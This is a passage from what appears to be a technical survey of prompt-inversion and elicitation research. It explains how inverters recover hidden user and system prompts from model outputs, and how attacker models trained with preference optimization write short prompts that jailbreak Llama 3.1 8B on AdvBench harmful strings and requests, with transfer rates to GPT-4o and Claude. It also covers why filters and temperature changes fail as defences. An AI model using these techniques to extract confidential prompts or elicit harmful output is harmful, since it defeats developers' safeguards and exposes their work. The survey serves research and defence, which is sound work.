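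Researchers often also measure how close the recovered prompt is in meaning to the original. An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. In practice, the scores bunch near the top of the scale. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on output text from Llama 2 Chat, it recovered no prompts exactly and had a BLEU score of 25.6, yet its cosine similarity was 90.2. Their inverter for probability vectors recovered nearly a quarter of the prompts exactly but scored only 93.6. Even guesses from GPT-3.5 with a BLEU score of 4.0 reached 77.9. The scale also depends on the embedding model. Ye and colleagues use a different one, and poor guesses in their tests score in the forties, so similarities from different papers are not comparable.

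These papers also ask GPT-4o to judge whether the true and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs. This allows for paraphrase, but the judge only predicts what the target model would do. Zhang and colleagues found the judge noisy. In one test, fine-tuning their inverter raised its BLEU score from 2.5 to 7.5, but the share of guesses the judge approved fell from 43.8 to 39.5 per cent.

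### Reading many outputs of one prompt

Output2prompt, the inverter built by Zhang and colleagues, takes many different answers to the same hidden prompt as input. They took 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M and sampled 64 outputs for each from the target model, 1.92 million in all. They set the temperature to 1.5. A high temperature makes sampling more random, so unlikely tokens appear more often and the 64 outputs differ. Each output was at most 32 tokens long for the Llama 2 base model and 64 for the chat version.

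The inverter is T5-base, the same pretrained model that Morris and colleagues used, with a modified encoder. Output2prompt encodes each of the 64 outputs separately and joins the results end to end, and the decoder uses all of them to generate the prompt. A standard encoder would compare every token with every other token across all the outputs, so memory use would grow with the square of their combined length. With 16 outputs, encoding them separately cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes and made training about four times as fast. It was less accurate, recovering 21.1 per cent of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, against 25.0 per cent for an inverter that encoded the outputs jointly. Training took four hours on one graphics card.

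All the results in the next table except the first row come from a single inverter trained on Llama 2 Chat's responses to Instructions-2M prompts. Unnatural Instructions is a set of machine-written tasks, and ShareGPT contains prompts that people typed into ChatGPT.

| Target model | Test prompts | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instructions-2M | 41.0 | 67.7 | 83.8 | 96.7 |
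| Llama 2 7B Chat | Instructions-2M | 21.1 | 56.8 | 79.5 | 96.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Instructions-2M | 9.0 | 33.4 | 61.5 | 93.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions-2M | 7.0 | 32.4 | 61.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 2B | Instructions-2M | 6.1 | 31.0 | 57.7 | 92.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Unnatural Instructions | near 0 | 4.4 | 36.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ShareGPT | near 0 | 2.5 | 29.5 | 84.2 |

On the base model, output2prompt beat the inverter that reads one full probability vector, which recovered 28.5 per cent of prompts exactly in the same comparison. On the chat model, output2prompt did worse, recovering 21.1 per cent exactly against the inverter's 26.6. Output text can compete with the vector because 64 outputs show how the model continues over thousands of tokens, while the vector describes only one position. PILS, the method of Nazir and colleagues, reads probabilities at many positions and does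 better than either on the chat model. Increasing the number of outputs from 64 to 256 raised output2prompt's BLEU on the chat model only from 56.8 to 57.7. Either the missing details rarely appear in the outputs, or an inverter trained on 64 outputs cannot make use of more.

Unfamiliar prompts reduce recovery quality far more than unfamiliar models do. Fine-tuning on a small sample of the new prompts raised BLEU to 29.5 on Unnatural Instructions, but only to 7.5 on ShareGPT.

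To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues sent the chatbot four ordinary requests, each for 16 short items, such as descriptions of itself or questions a user might ask it, for a total of 64 outputs. They trained a separate inverter on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the BLEU score was 36.8 and the judge approved 99 per cent of the guesses. On 29 real system prompts, BLEU fell to 6.4 and approval to 65.5 per cent.

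The synthetic prompts share an opening phrase, a style and a typical length of about 200 tokens, so the inverter could learn these features in training without inferring them from the outputs. A test on longer prompts supports this: the true prompts averaged 433 tokens, but the recovered ones averaged 204. BLEU fell from 36.7 at the usual length to 14.0, while cosine similarity fell only from 97.8 to 97.4. A recovered prompt that summarizes the original in this way may be enough to clone an app, which is the use Zhang and colleagues have in mind, but it would not give an observer the developer's actual wording.

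### One output or several

Observers can't always collect 64 answers to the same prompt. Ye and colleagues consider two settings. When the target is a user prompt, the observer sees only one response to what someone else typed, for example because the observer's computer runs the last layers of a model shared among several machines. When the target is a system prompt, the observer can query the service directly and collect several responses generated under the same hidden instructions. Their inverter, Inv²A, reads one output for a user prompt and eight for a system prompt.

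In both cases the observer needs the target model's weights, because Inv²A uses the target model as its own decoder. The idea is that a model trained to produce answers from prompts has also learned something about recovering prompts from answers. But feeding the outputs back in does not work by itself. Ye and colleagues got a BLEU score of only 4.75 when they tried this with GPT-2, so they placed a trained encoder in front of the target model.

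T5's encoder reads the output, and a linear layer converts the result into vectors of the size the target model expects. The target model receives these vectors together with its own embeddings of the output text and generates a guess at the prompt. Training changes only the encoder and the linear layer, which have 113 million parameters, about half as many as output2prompt.

Training begins with contrastive learning, which pulls together the encodings of outputs from the same prompt and pushes apart those from different prompts. This should make the encoding depend less on random variation in sampling. The encoder and linear layer then learn from pairs of outputs and prompts. Each dataset supplied 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts.

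The table compares Inv²A with output2prompt, which was retrained on the same number of outputs. The target model is Llama 2 7B Chat. The user-prompt figures are averages over eight datasets.

| Case | Inverter | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Approved by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt, 1 output | Output2prompt | 4.0 | 35.3 | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| User prompt, 1 output | Inv²A | 10.4 | 41.8 | 65.9 | 74.5 |
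| System prompt, 8 outputs | Output2prompt | 0.0 | 21.3 | 49.9 | 79.2 |
| System prompt, 8 outputs | Inv²A | 0.4 | 24.3 | 53.3 | 94.2 |

Most of the gap in exact matches comes from one dataset of mathematical questions, on which Inv²A recovered 44 per cent of prompts exactly and output2prompt recovered none. Without that dataset, Inv²A averages 5.6 per cent and output2prompt 4.6 per cent. Their token F1 scores on the mathematical questions were almost equal, at 94.3 and 93.3, so output2prompt probably made the same small mistake repeatedly. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned the target model on each dataset before testing, to make it follow the prompts more closely. Its outputs may therefore have contained more information about the prompts than those of the model as released.

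Using the target model as the decoder mattered less than the theory implies. Replacing it with Qwen2, a different open model, lowered BLEU only from 35.2 to 33.4. Much of the benefit may come from using a large, well-trained language model to write the guess.

The inverter also works to some extent on target models it was not trained for. On the familiar datasets, it exactly recovered 6.8 per cent of prompts for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 1.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 0.9 per cent for Qwen2 7B. On unfamiliar prompts from Anthropic HH, the figures were 6.3, 1.9 and 0.8 per cent. GPT-4o, given only four worked examples and no training, recovered 6.2, 1.4 and 1.1 per cent of the same Anthropic HH prompts, so the trained inverter had no clear advantage in exact recovery on them.

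Inv²A can also add a search step. If the guessed prompt makes the observed output improbable, the target model rewrites the output in several ways and the inverter guesses a prompt from each version. Inv²A then keeps the guess that makes the original output most probable. One round raised exact recovery from 6.65 to 7.05 per cent. The search can replace a guess that doesn't fit the output, but it can't distinguish "3-1" from "1+1" if both make "2" equally probable.

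### Predicting text backwards

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train an inverter to predict each token from the ones after it (previous-token prediction). Given a response, the inverter generates the prompt from its last token to its first.

The training data come from the target model, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters. Suhail and colleagues have it generate a 256-token sequence starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They then reverse the token order in each sequence and use the results to train a second model, which has the same architecture as the target but starts from random weights. Each pass through the vocabulary uses about 38 million newly generated tokens, which take about an hour to produce on one graphics card.

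The inverter then trains briefly on 400 ShareGPT prompts, each joined to the target model's response and reversed in the same way. To invert a new response, it reads the response backward and generates further tokens, which are then put in normal order. It needs one response and no access to weights or probabilities, but recovering the exact tokens requires the target model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

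Before the ShareGPT stage, the inverter has not been trained on any human-written prompts. Its prior comes from text the target model generates from a single starting token. Output2prompt's prior comes from T5's original training and a collection of instructions.

Suhail and colleagues also define the goal differently. They count a prompt x as a solution for a response y if it belongs to the set

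X_y = {x : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε}.

Here P(· | x) is the distribution of the target model's responses to x, S measures how far these are from y, and ε is the tolerance. (They call S a similarity measure, but the inequality requires low values to mean a close match.) This set is the preimage of y, meaning all prompts that lead to y or something close enough.

Under this definition, the "Bogotá" problem disappears, because the question about Colombia, its paraphrase and the request to repeat the word are all correct answers. But success no longer shows that anyone's prompt has leaked. An inverter that always generated a request to repeat the output could score perfectly on a target model that complies. The definition suits elicitation, for which other researchers also use reverse models. Suhail and colleagues mention finding the various prompts that lead to an undesirable response, so that a developer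 can restrict them.

They compare each recovered prompt with the original, then run the target model on the recovered prompt and compare the new response with the original response. The table gives results for 100 ShareGPT test prompts on the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

| Comparison | Inverter | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
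|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with original prompt | Previous-token prediction | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 |
| Prompt with original prompt | Output2prompt | 40.6 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| New response with original response | Previous-token prediction | 64.9 | 71.4 | 88.1 |
| New response with original response | Output2prompt | 33.6 | 64.2 | 86.2 |

Previous-token prediction scores much higher than output2prompt on BLEU, while output2prompt scores slightly higher on the other two measures of the prompt. The backward model's scores fall into two groups, as it recovers many prompts almost perfectly and a smaller number poorly.

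Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6. These scores are impossible under the usual definitions, because every exact match has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 cannot be lower than the exact-match rate. They may instead have compared tokens position by position, in which case one extra word near the start of a guess would make most of the rest count as wrong. Either way, the 64.8 cannot be compared with the exact-match rates of other inverters.

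Running the target model on the recovered prompt is a more direct test than asking a judge, but the result depends on how close the new response must be to the original. In one example, the original prompt asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. The recovered prompt asked about reducing "the difficulty level in the market" for a product that was "double-crossing" a new venture. The new response discussed suppliers and operations, but Suhail and colleagues describe it as consistent with the first. They report average similarities but not the share of prompts that fall within a stated ε. If the target model samples its responses, even the original prompt will not reproduce its output exactly, and they do not report how close it would come.

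Performance again drops on unfamiliar material. An inverter fine-tuned on 30,000 Instructions-2M prompts and tested on ShareGPT had a BLEU score of 25.8 for prompts and 13.3 for responses. On responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, which has a different vocabulary, BLEU for prompts was 17. When Suhail and colleagues applied the inverter to GPT-4o, it reconstructed a question about how to find out competitors' pricing strategies as a request for pricing trends and ways to gain market share.

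### Defences

Raising the temperature makes a prompt harder to recover from one output but easier to recover from many. Ye and colleagues found that, with one output, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered Inv²A's BLEU score from 35.4 to 30.1 and exact recovery from 6.9 to 4.6 per cent. With 64 outputs, raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased output2prompt's BLEU score from 45.0 to 56.9, because more varied outputs reveal more about the prompt. A provider that raises the temperature to protect single responses may therefore make the prompt easier to recover for someone who collects many.

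Ye and colleagues also added random noise to the first layer of the target model. This hindered recovery more than raising the temperature did, but damaged the model's normal responses. The setting they considered a reasonable compromise still lowered the BLEU score of those responses by about 8 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues argue that filters that look for suspicious requests are ineffective against output2prompt because it asks only ordinary questions, but they did not test any filters. In one of their examples, a line in the system prompt forbidding repetition stopped Llama 2 Chat from reciting its instructions on request. Such a line doesn't prevent the chatbot from describing what it can do, and output2prompt works from those descriptions.

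## From reverse models to prompts that elicit a chosen response

The inverters in the last two sections search for the prompt that someone actually used, while attacker models search for any prompt that gets the desired response. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models* (Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, 2023) searches for such prompts with a language model that writes from back to front.

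### Reading text from right to left

A reverse language model predicts each token from the ones after it, so it builds up the probability of a text q of n tokens from the last token to the first:

P(q) = P(q_n) · P(q_{n−1} | q_n) · … · P(q_1 | q_2, …, q_n).

As *BayesPrompt* (2026) explains, developers train a reverse model separately on reversed text instead of converting a forward model. Pfau and colleagues pretrained theirs this way.

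*LEDOM* (2025) describes a later reverse model that works back from a numerical result to equations that lead to it, and can supply the words before "is the author of Harry Potter". In one case the model also produced harmful text that an ordinary chat model's safeguards would have blocked, because existing safety training does not carry over to backward generation.

A reverse model trained on general text learns what usually precedes a passage in that text. Its posterior over prompts therefore uses the likelihood that a human writer would continue x with y, but elicitation requires the likelihood that the target model would. Web pages often put "J.K. Rowling" before "is the author of Harry Potter", but a chat model that receives only the name is more likely to reply with a short biography. Li and colleagues also distinguish between inverting natural language and inverting a particular model.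 To account for this difference, Suhail and colleagues trained their backward inverter on the target model's own output. Li and colleagues train an ordinary left-to-right model on examples in which the response comes before the prompt.

### An objective with three terms

Li and colleagues call their attacker model an investigator. It reads a wanted output y and samples a prompt x from a distribution p_θ(x | y), where θ stands for its trainable weights. With p_m for the target model's probabilities, training tries to maximize

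L = E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ · E[−log p_θ(x | y)] − β₂ · E[−log p_m(x)],

where E is the average over wanted outputs and over the prompts the attacker model writes for them. The first term is the elicitation log-probability. The second is the bonus for variety mentioned in the first section, measured by the attacker model's entropy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many prompts. The third is the penalty on prompts that the target model finds improbable.

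When both weights are 1, the three terms for a single output y combine into

E[log p_m(y | x) + log p_m(x) − log p_θ(x | y)].

By Bayes' rule, the first two logarithms add up to log p_m(y) + log p_m(x | y), so the expression equals

log p_m(y) − E[log p_θ(x | y) − log p_m(x | y)].

The remaining average is the KL divergence from the attacker model's distribution to the true posterior, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since log p_m(y) does not depend on the attacker model, the objective reaches its maximum exactly when the model samples from the posterior.

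In the Paris example from the first section, the three products of prior and likelihood sum to 0.88, so the best possible value of the objective is ln 0.88, or −0.13. An attacker model that always asked about the capital of France would score ln 0.54, or −0.62. One that always asked for repetition would score ln 0.10, or −2.30, even though its prompt always elicits the response.

The abstract of the conference version says that Li and colleagues train their models to emulate the posterior. Their experiments do not use unit weights, however. In the main test, β₁ is 0.6 and β₂ is 0.1. For general weights, the same kind of calculation gives an ideal distribution proportional to

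p_m(y | x)^(1/β₁) · p_m(x)^(β₂/β₁).

With these values the exponent on the prior is only a sixth, so the prior has little effect. In the Paris example, the ideal attacker model would choose the question about the capital 38 per cent of the time, the Olympics question 28 per cent and the request to repeat 34 per cent. This spread is useful to someone who wants several different ways to elicit an output.

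### Learning from swapped pairs

The first training stage is much like the training of the text inverters in the previous section. Li and colleagues collect the target model's greedy answers to prompts from a dataset, then fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, to write each prompt from its answer.

The dataset sets the attacker model's prior. For experiments on chat models, Li and colleagues mostly used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept the opening message of each conversation if it had between 128 and 1,024 characters, and removed near-duplicates because a few users had sent many similar prompts. That left 110,163 pairs.

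After this stage, the attacker model writes prompts on the right subject. For an output about teaching strategies, it tends to propose prompts about education. But the target model often assigns a low probability to the exact desired text when given such a prompt, and the training so far has not rewarded prompts for their effect on the target model.

### Preference optimization and the pull towards repetition

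The second stage supplies that reward through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is better. For each wanted output, the attacker model samples several prompts, five in the main test. The target model then computes the probability of the output after each of them. In every pair drawn from the sample, the prompt with the higher probability is the winner x^w and the other is the loser x^l. Training then maximizes

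log σ( β log [p_θ(x^w | y) / p_ref(x^w | y)] − β log [p_θ(x^l | y) / p_ref(x^l | y)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p_ref is a frozen reference copy of the attacker model. The expression grows when the attacker model makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely than the reference does. Because the target model only scores finished prompts, the discreteness of tokens is no obstacle.

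DPO approximately maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Li and colleagues show that this quantity equals their objective with β₁ = β₂ = β if the reference is the target model's distribution over prompts. In their algorithm, though, the reference is the attacker model, and they repeat the procedure with new samples from its latest version.

Such repetition sharpens the distribution. Suppose that the supervised model in the Paris example samples from the posterior, that β is 0.1, and that each round reaches its ideal solution, which becomes the next round's reference. Each round then multiplies every prompt's probability by its likelihood to the tenth power and rescales. The probability of the request to repeat rises from 11 per cent to 32, then 59, then 81. With more rounds it would approach 100 per cent, even though its likelihood is only 1.0 against 0.9.

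Real training runs showed the same tendency, in the mode collapse towards repetition mentioned in the first section. For the output "over the lazy dog", the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" works well, and so does a request to repeat the words. The request works for almost any output because language models copy readily, whereas the fox prompt depends on knowing the sentence. A model that has to find prompts for thousands of outputs can therefore raise its reward on nearly all of them by learning to ask for repetition.

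The collapse can also take a less obvious form. One test output was an encyclopedia-style passage on the red panda, covering its native range and scientific family. The supervised model proposed an introduction to the animal as a popular zoo exhibit. The DPO model proposed a prompt that already contained most of the passage, so the target model only had to repeat it.

Too many DPO rounds can also ruin the attacker model. In experiments on harmful strings, performance rose at first but could then fall sharply, with the model producing gibberish. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is training on samples that have become too uniform.

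### Penalizing strategies already found

To get variety back, Li and colleagues train a series of attacker models, each of which loses reward for prompts that its predecessors would have written. In round i the reward is

log p_m(y | x) − λ log p^(i−1)(x | y), with λ = β₁ − β₂,

where p^(i−1) is the average of the models from earlier rounds. The first round is plain DPO. Each new model starts again from the supervised one, so it does not inherit the previous round's habits.

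In the Paris example, suppose that after the first round the model produces the request to repeat 81 per cent of the time, the question about the capital 19 per cent and the Olympics question 0.2 per cent. With λ = 0.5, their second-round rewards are about 0.10, 0.74 and 2.79. The Olympics question has the lowest likelihood of the three but the highest reward, because the first model almost never produces it.

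The procedure is a form of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that improves a solution by repeatedly optimizing a linear approximation of the objective and mixing the result into the current solution. Li and colleagues rewrite their objective as

E[log p_m(y | x)] + λ · entropy − β₂ · KL(p_θ ‖ p_m).

They linearize the first two terms and leave the third unchanged. The derivative of the entropy at the current average is −log p^(i−1)(x | y), up to a constant, which is the penalty in the reward. DPO with regularization weight β₂ then approximately solves the resulting problem. Averaging the models with equal weight means drawing each prompt from one of them, picked at random.

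The penalty can fail if the model used to compute it has collapsed too far, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on a few exact wordings gives little penalty to slight rewordings of them. For the chat experiments, Li and colleagues ran fifteen DPO iterations per round and kept the best model as that round's attacker. They used the model from the second iteration to penalize later rounds, because it tended to follow a similar strategy in more varied words. Attacker models trained by reward alone can collapse in the same way, and other researchers have countered this with novelty bonuses.

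### A test with known prompts

Li and colleagues tested each stage on outputs known to have a good prompt. They took 4,096 passages of 64 tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continue them greedily. The attacker model was given only the continuations and had to produce prompts for them, which could differ from the originals. Its training used 1,000,000 other FineWeb pairs in the supervised stage and 25,000 continuations, without their prompts, in the later stages.

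In the next table, the average score is the mean elicitation log-probability over sampled prompts, and the best score is computed from only the best of several sampled prompts for each output.

| Attacker model | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
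| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The scores are probably averages per token, since a total of −1 would mean that the target model produced the whole passage about one time in three. If so, the supervised model's best prompts give the tokens of the wanted text a geometric mean probability of 0.43, and the combined model's best prompts give them 0.59.

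DPO raised the average score but more than halved the entropy. The second round increased variety but lowered the elicitation score, and later rounds recovered most of that drop. On the red panda passage, the second-round model wrote a list of facts and measurements, while the third-round model wrote the opening of a news report about the species. The combined model's average score is worse than that of DPO alone, but its best score is better. This is the expected benefit of variety when someone can try several prompts and keep the best one.

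The combined model's entropy, 1.432, equals the mean of the four rounds' entropies to three decimals. A mixture of models with different strategies should have a higher entropy than the mean of its parts, so this figure probably understates the combined model's variety. Running the procedure for nine rounds instead of four brought little improvement.

Li and colleagues set out to find prompts that score at least as well as the originals, but they do not report the originals' score in this test, so we cannot tell whether −0.528 reached that goal. The figures do show that each stage changed the attacker model as intended.

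### Harmful strings and requests

Li and colleagues also used the method for jailbreaking, which means getting a safety-trained model to produce something it would normally refuse. Their targets came from AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They used 574 harmful strings, which the target model has to output word for word under greedy decoding, and a subset of 50 harmful requests.

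A request has no single correct answer, so for each one Li and colleagues chose a compliant opening sentence as the output to elicit. Because a target model can write such an opening and then say nothing harmful, they added a judge's harmfulness rating to the training reward. They measured success with a separate judge based on GPT-4, which they note can produce false positives.

The table gives the share of targets, in per cent, that at least one of 25 prompts elicited from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

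| Attacker model | Harmful strings | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.6 | 42 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 98.8 | 98 |
| Round 2 | 95.3 | 88 |
| Round 3 | 97.6 | 80 |
| Round 4 | 98.1 | 86 |
| All four rounds combined | 97.7 | 98 |

Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report 100 per cent on the requests for DPO alone, a difference of one request out of fifty.

The jump from 2.6 to 98.8 per cent on strings is the clearest sign of what preference optimization adds. The examples that Li and colleagues print suggest a simple explanation. The prompts from all four rounds contain the wanted string and an instruction to repeat it, and they differ mainly in how that instruction is worded. On this task, the higher entropy of the later rounds reflects different wording more than different strategies. Making a model repeat a sentence the user has just supplied is also a less serious failure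 than getting it to disclose something new.

The training data also made the test easier. For the DPO stage, Li and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B sample items from the test set and had it write 5,000 new targets. The attacker model therefore trained on close imitations of the test targets, though not on the targets themselves. High success on this test is weak evidence of how large the generalization gap would be on targets from another source.

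GCG's published success rates on AdvBench are 57 per cent for strings and 56 per cent for requests. Li and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because GCG was tested on Llama 2 with a different selection of test items. An adaptive search method from 2024 also reached 100 per cent on the requests. The attacker model's prompts were, however, short and readable, with no more than 128 tokens each.

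Even an attacker model with 1 billion parameters, trained with DPO alone, elicited 100 per cent of the strings and 84 per cent of the requests from the 8-billion-parameter target. An 8-billion-parameter attacker model in the same comparison elicited 99 per cent of the strings and 100 per cent of the requests.

### Transfer to other models

The DPO attacker model was trained only against Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues then tried its prompts on other models from 2024. The last column gives results for an attacker model whose supervised stage used UltraChat, a fully synthetic collection of instructions, instead of WildChat. All figures are percentages of targets elicited with 25 prompts.

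| Model under test | Strings | Requests | Requests, UltraChat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (trained against) | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8 | 98 | 88 |
| GPT-4o, prompt as system message | 10.6 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 9.4 | 16 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9 | 26 | 0 |

The prompts transferred well to a much larger model in the same family but poorly to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Low transfer alone does not show that those models would resist an attacker trained against them.

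Li and colleagues ran the UltraChat version because WildChat may contain real users' jailbreak attempts, from which an attacker model could learn. With UltraChat, success on the original target did not change, but success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26 per cent to zero. Much of the transfer to closed models may therefore have come from strategies that people had already invented. However, the two datasets also differ in other ways, including size, and each percentage is based on only 50 requests.

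### Behaviours described in words

Many behaviours of interest, such as supporting a common misconception, have no fixed wording. Li and colleagues express such a behaviour as a rubric R, which is a question about the response, and a wanted answer a. Given R and a response y, a judge model assigns the probability p_v(a | R, y) to the wanted answer.

Li and colleagues split the search into two stages. A first model reads the rubric and writes a response that would satisfy it. A second model, the earlier attacker model, then looks for a prompt that elicits this response. Both stages are string problems, so both can use supervised training, DPO and Frank-Wolfe rounds. To make training examples for the first stage, they collected ordinary responses from the target model, had GPT-4o mini write a question about each one, and had the judge answer it. The first model then trains on these examples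 in reverse, with the question and answer as input and the response as output.

A simpler method would train in a single stage, using the judge's score directly as the reward for the prompt. In Li and colleagues' comparison on rubrics from UltraChat prompts, one-stage DPO left the mean log-probability of the wanted answer at −1.13, the same as after supervised training. With two-stage DPO, the attacker model reached −0.70, slightly better than the original prompts' −0.77.

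One likely reason for the difference is that the judge's ratings give a weaker signal than the probability of a specific response. If none of an attacker model's prompts leads to the behaviour, the judge rates them all low, which leaves little basis for choosing among them. The probability still varies from prompt to prompt, even when the target model would almost never produce the response. The drawback of using this probability is that the first stage commits to one response when many others would have satisfied the rubric.

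For hallucinations, Li and colleagues took 3,600 incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and looked for prompts that would make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct support them. For what they call aberrant behaviours, they used GPT-4o to extract 3,804 descriptions from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and looked for prompts that would make the model's response fit the description. ASR@25 is a percentage, and the judge score is again the mean log-probability of the wanted answer.

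| Attacker model | Hallucinations, ASR@25 | Judge score | Aberrant behaviours, ASR@25 | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 81.7 | −3.047 | 75.5 | −1.226 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 83.7 | −2.685 | 80.6 | −0.802 |
| Round 2 | 84.9 | −2.584 | 80.5 | −0.814 |
| Round 3 | 84.4 | −2.568 | 80.9 | −0.774 |
| All rounds combined | 85.2 | −2.612 | 80.7 | −0.798 |

Supervised training alone accounts for most of the success. The later stages together add 3.5 points for hallucinations and about 5 for aberrant behaviours. Mixing prompts from different rounds helped more when the total number of prompts also increased. Taking 25 from each of the three rounds, 75 in all, raised the hallucination figure to 93 per cent, though some of that gain would have come from tripling the number of tries with any one model.

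The judge also accepted different kinds of response as successes. For the misconception that the colour red angers bulls, the attacker model asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull. The target model replied that the movement and colour of the cape stimulate the animal's instinct to charge, which is a factual error in answer to an innocent question. For the misconception that a vampire's bite turns its victim into a vampire, the attacker model wrote a first-person account of such a bite, and the target model continued the story. That response supports the false claim, but it isn't evidence that the target model would state the claim as fact.

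The results for aberrant behaviours raise a similar doubt. In Li and colleagues' printed examples for DPO and the later rounds, the prompts ask the target model to rewrite a first-person passage by someone who cannot throw things away. The response shows the trait because the passage already did. This is close to the repetition strategy, which this setting should have ruled out. An 81 per cent success rate on such prompts measures the target model's willingness to write in a given voice more than any tendency of its own. Li and colleagues acknowledge some exploitation of the judges and call for more reliable ones.

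### Bounding the rate of rare behaviours

Four of the seven researchers behind the investigator models work at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for overseeing AI systems. Its later work concerns behaviours that are rare even after a well-chosen prompt. If a behaviour appears in only one of a thousand sampled responses, an attacker model trained on those samples receives almost no reward. Transluce's *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) introduced the propensity bound, or PRBO, to address this problem. According to the summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the PRBO is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion stated in words.

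The method samples from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, explain that it then adjusts the reward by how likely each response would have been under the original target model, relative to the modified one. A simple bound of this kind applies to behaviours that a response either shows or doesn't. Let q be a model that produces only responses with the behaviour. Then

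log P(behaviour | x) ≥ E[log p_m(y | x) − log q(y | x)],

where the average is over responses y sampled from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

Suppose only two responses to a prompt show a behaviour, and the target model assigns them probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002. The true rate is 0.0008, so direct sampling would produce the behaviour once in 1,250 responses on average. If q produces each of the two half the time, the bound is the average of ln(0.0006/0.5) and ln(0.0002/0.5), which corresponds to a rate of 0.00069. The bound would be exact if q sampled the two responses in a ratio of three to one, as the target model does. Every sample from q contributes to the estimate, so the attacker model can learn from small improvements in a prompt even when it still rarely elicits the behaviour.

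The behaviour occurs after the prompt at least as often as the bound indicates, so a high bound guarantees that it is frequent. The behaviour may still be frequent when the bound is low, because q may be a poor match for the way the target model would show it.

Transluce used the bound to train attacker models by reinforcement learning against Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models. According to 3Blue1Brown, the attacks revealed previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. In an independent test, Burzyński and colleagues found that attacker models trained with the bound on a single behaviour mostly failed, while those trained on several behaviours at once did better than the alternatives.

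The bound applies to responses to a given prompt and doesn't measure how often real users send such prompts. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains in her talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the trained attackers find situations that can elicit a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in the world. She suggests measuring behaviours on real user data where it is available, or building realistic simulated users.

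In July 2026, Transluce published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of such findings. It documents more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. In one harmless pattern, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian when asked in English about a lifeboat dilemma. The researchers sampled many responses to the same prompts to estimate how often each pattern occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of responses and others consistently. Direct sampling is practical at those rates, but a bound is more useful for rarer behaviours.

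Chowdhury and colleagues describe two ways of finding prompts for this catalogue. One is a search that uses the target model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other is to generate and test prompts in bulk. Neither method, as described, involves a trained investigator. Their search exploited weaknesses in the judge, much as the trained models had. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge labelled advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people review the transcripts the search found, and revised each rubric until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers'.

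All these methods elicit a behaviour with a single message. Li and colleagues left longer conversations to future work. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies them, and groups elicitation methods into three families by how they interact with the target model.

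## Training an attacker on prompts found by search

Li and colleagues first trained their attacker models on prompts that people had written, and at that stage the models rarely elicited a harmful string. A search can supply better examples by finding prompts that work for some training requests. An attacker model learns to write similar prompts, then proposes candidates for the next search.

The methods in this section all look for a suffix, a short text placed after a request so that the target model complies instead of refusing. The request stays fixed, so the search only chooses about 20 or 30 tokens.

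### Which suffixes to keep

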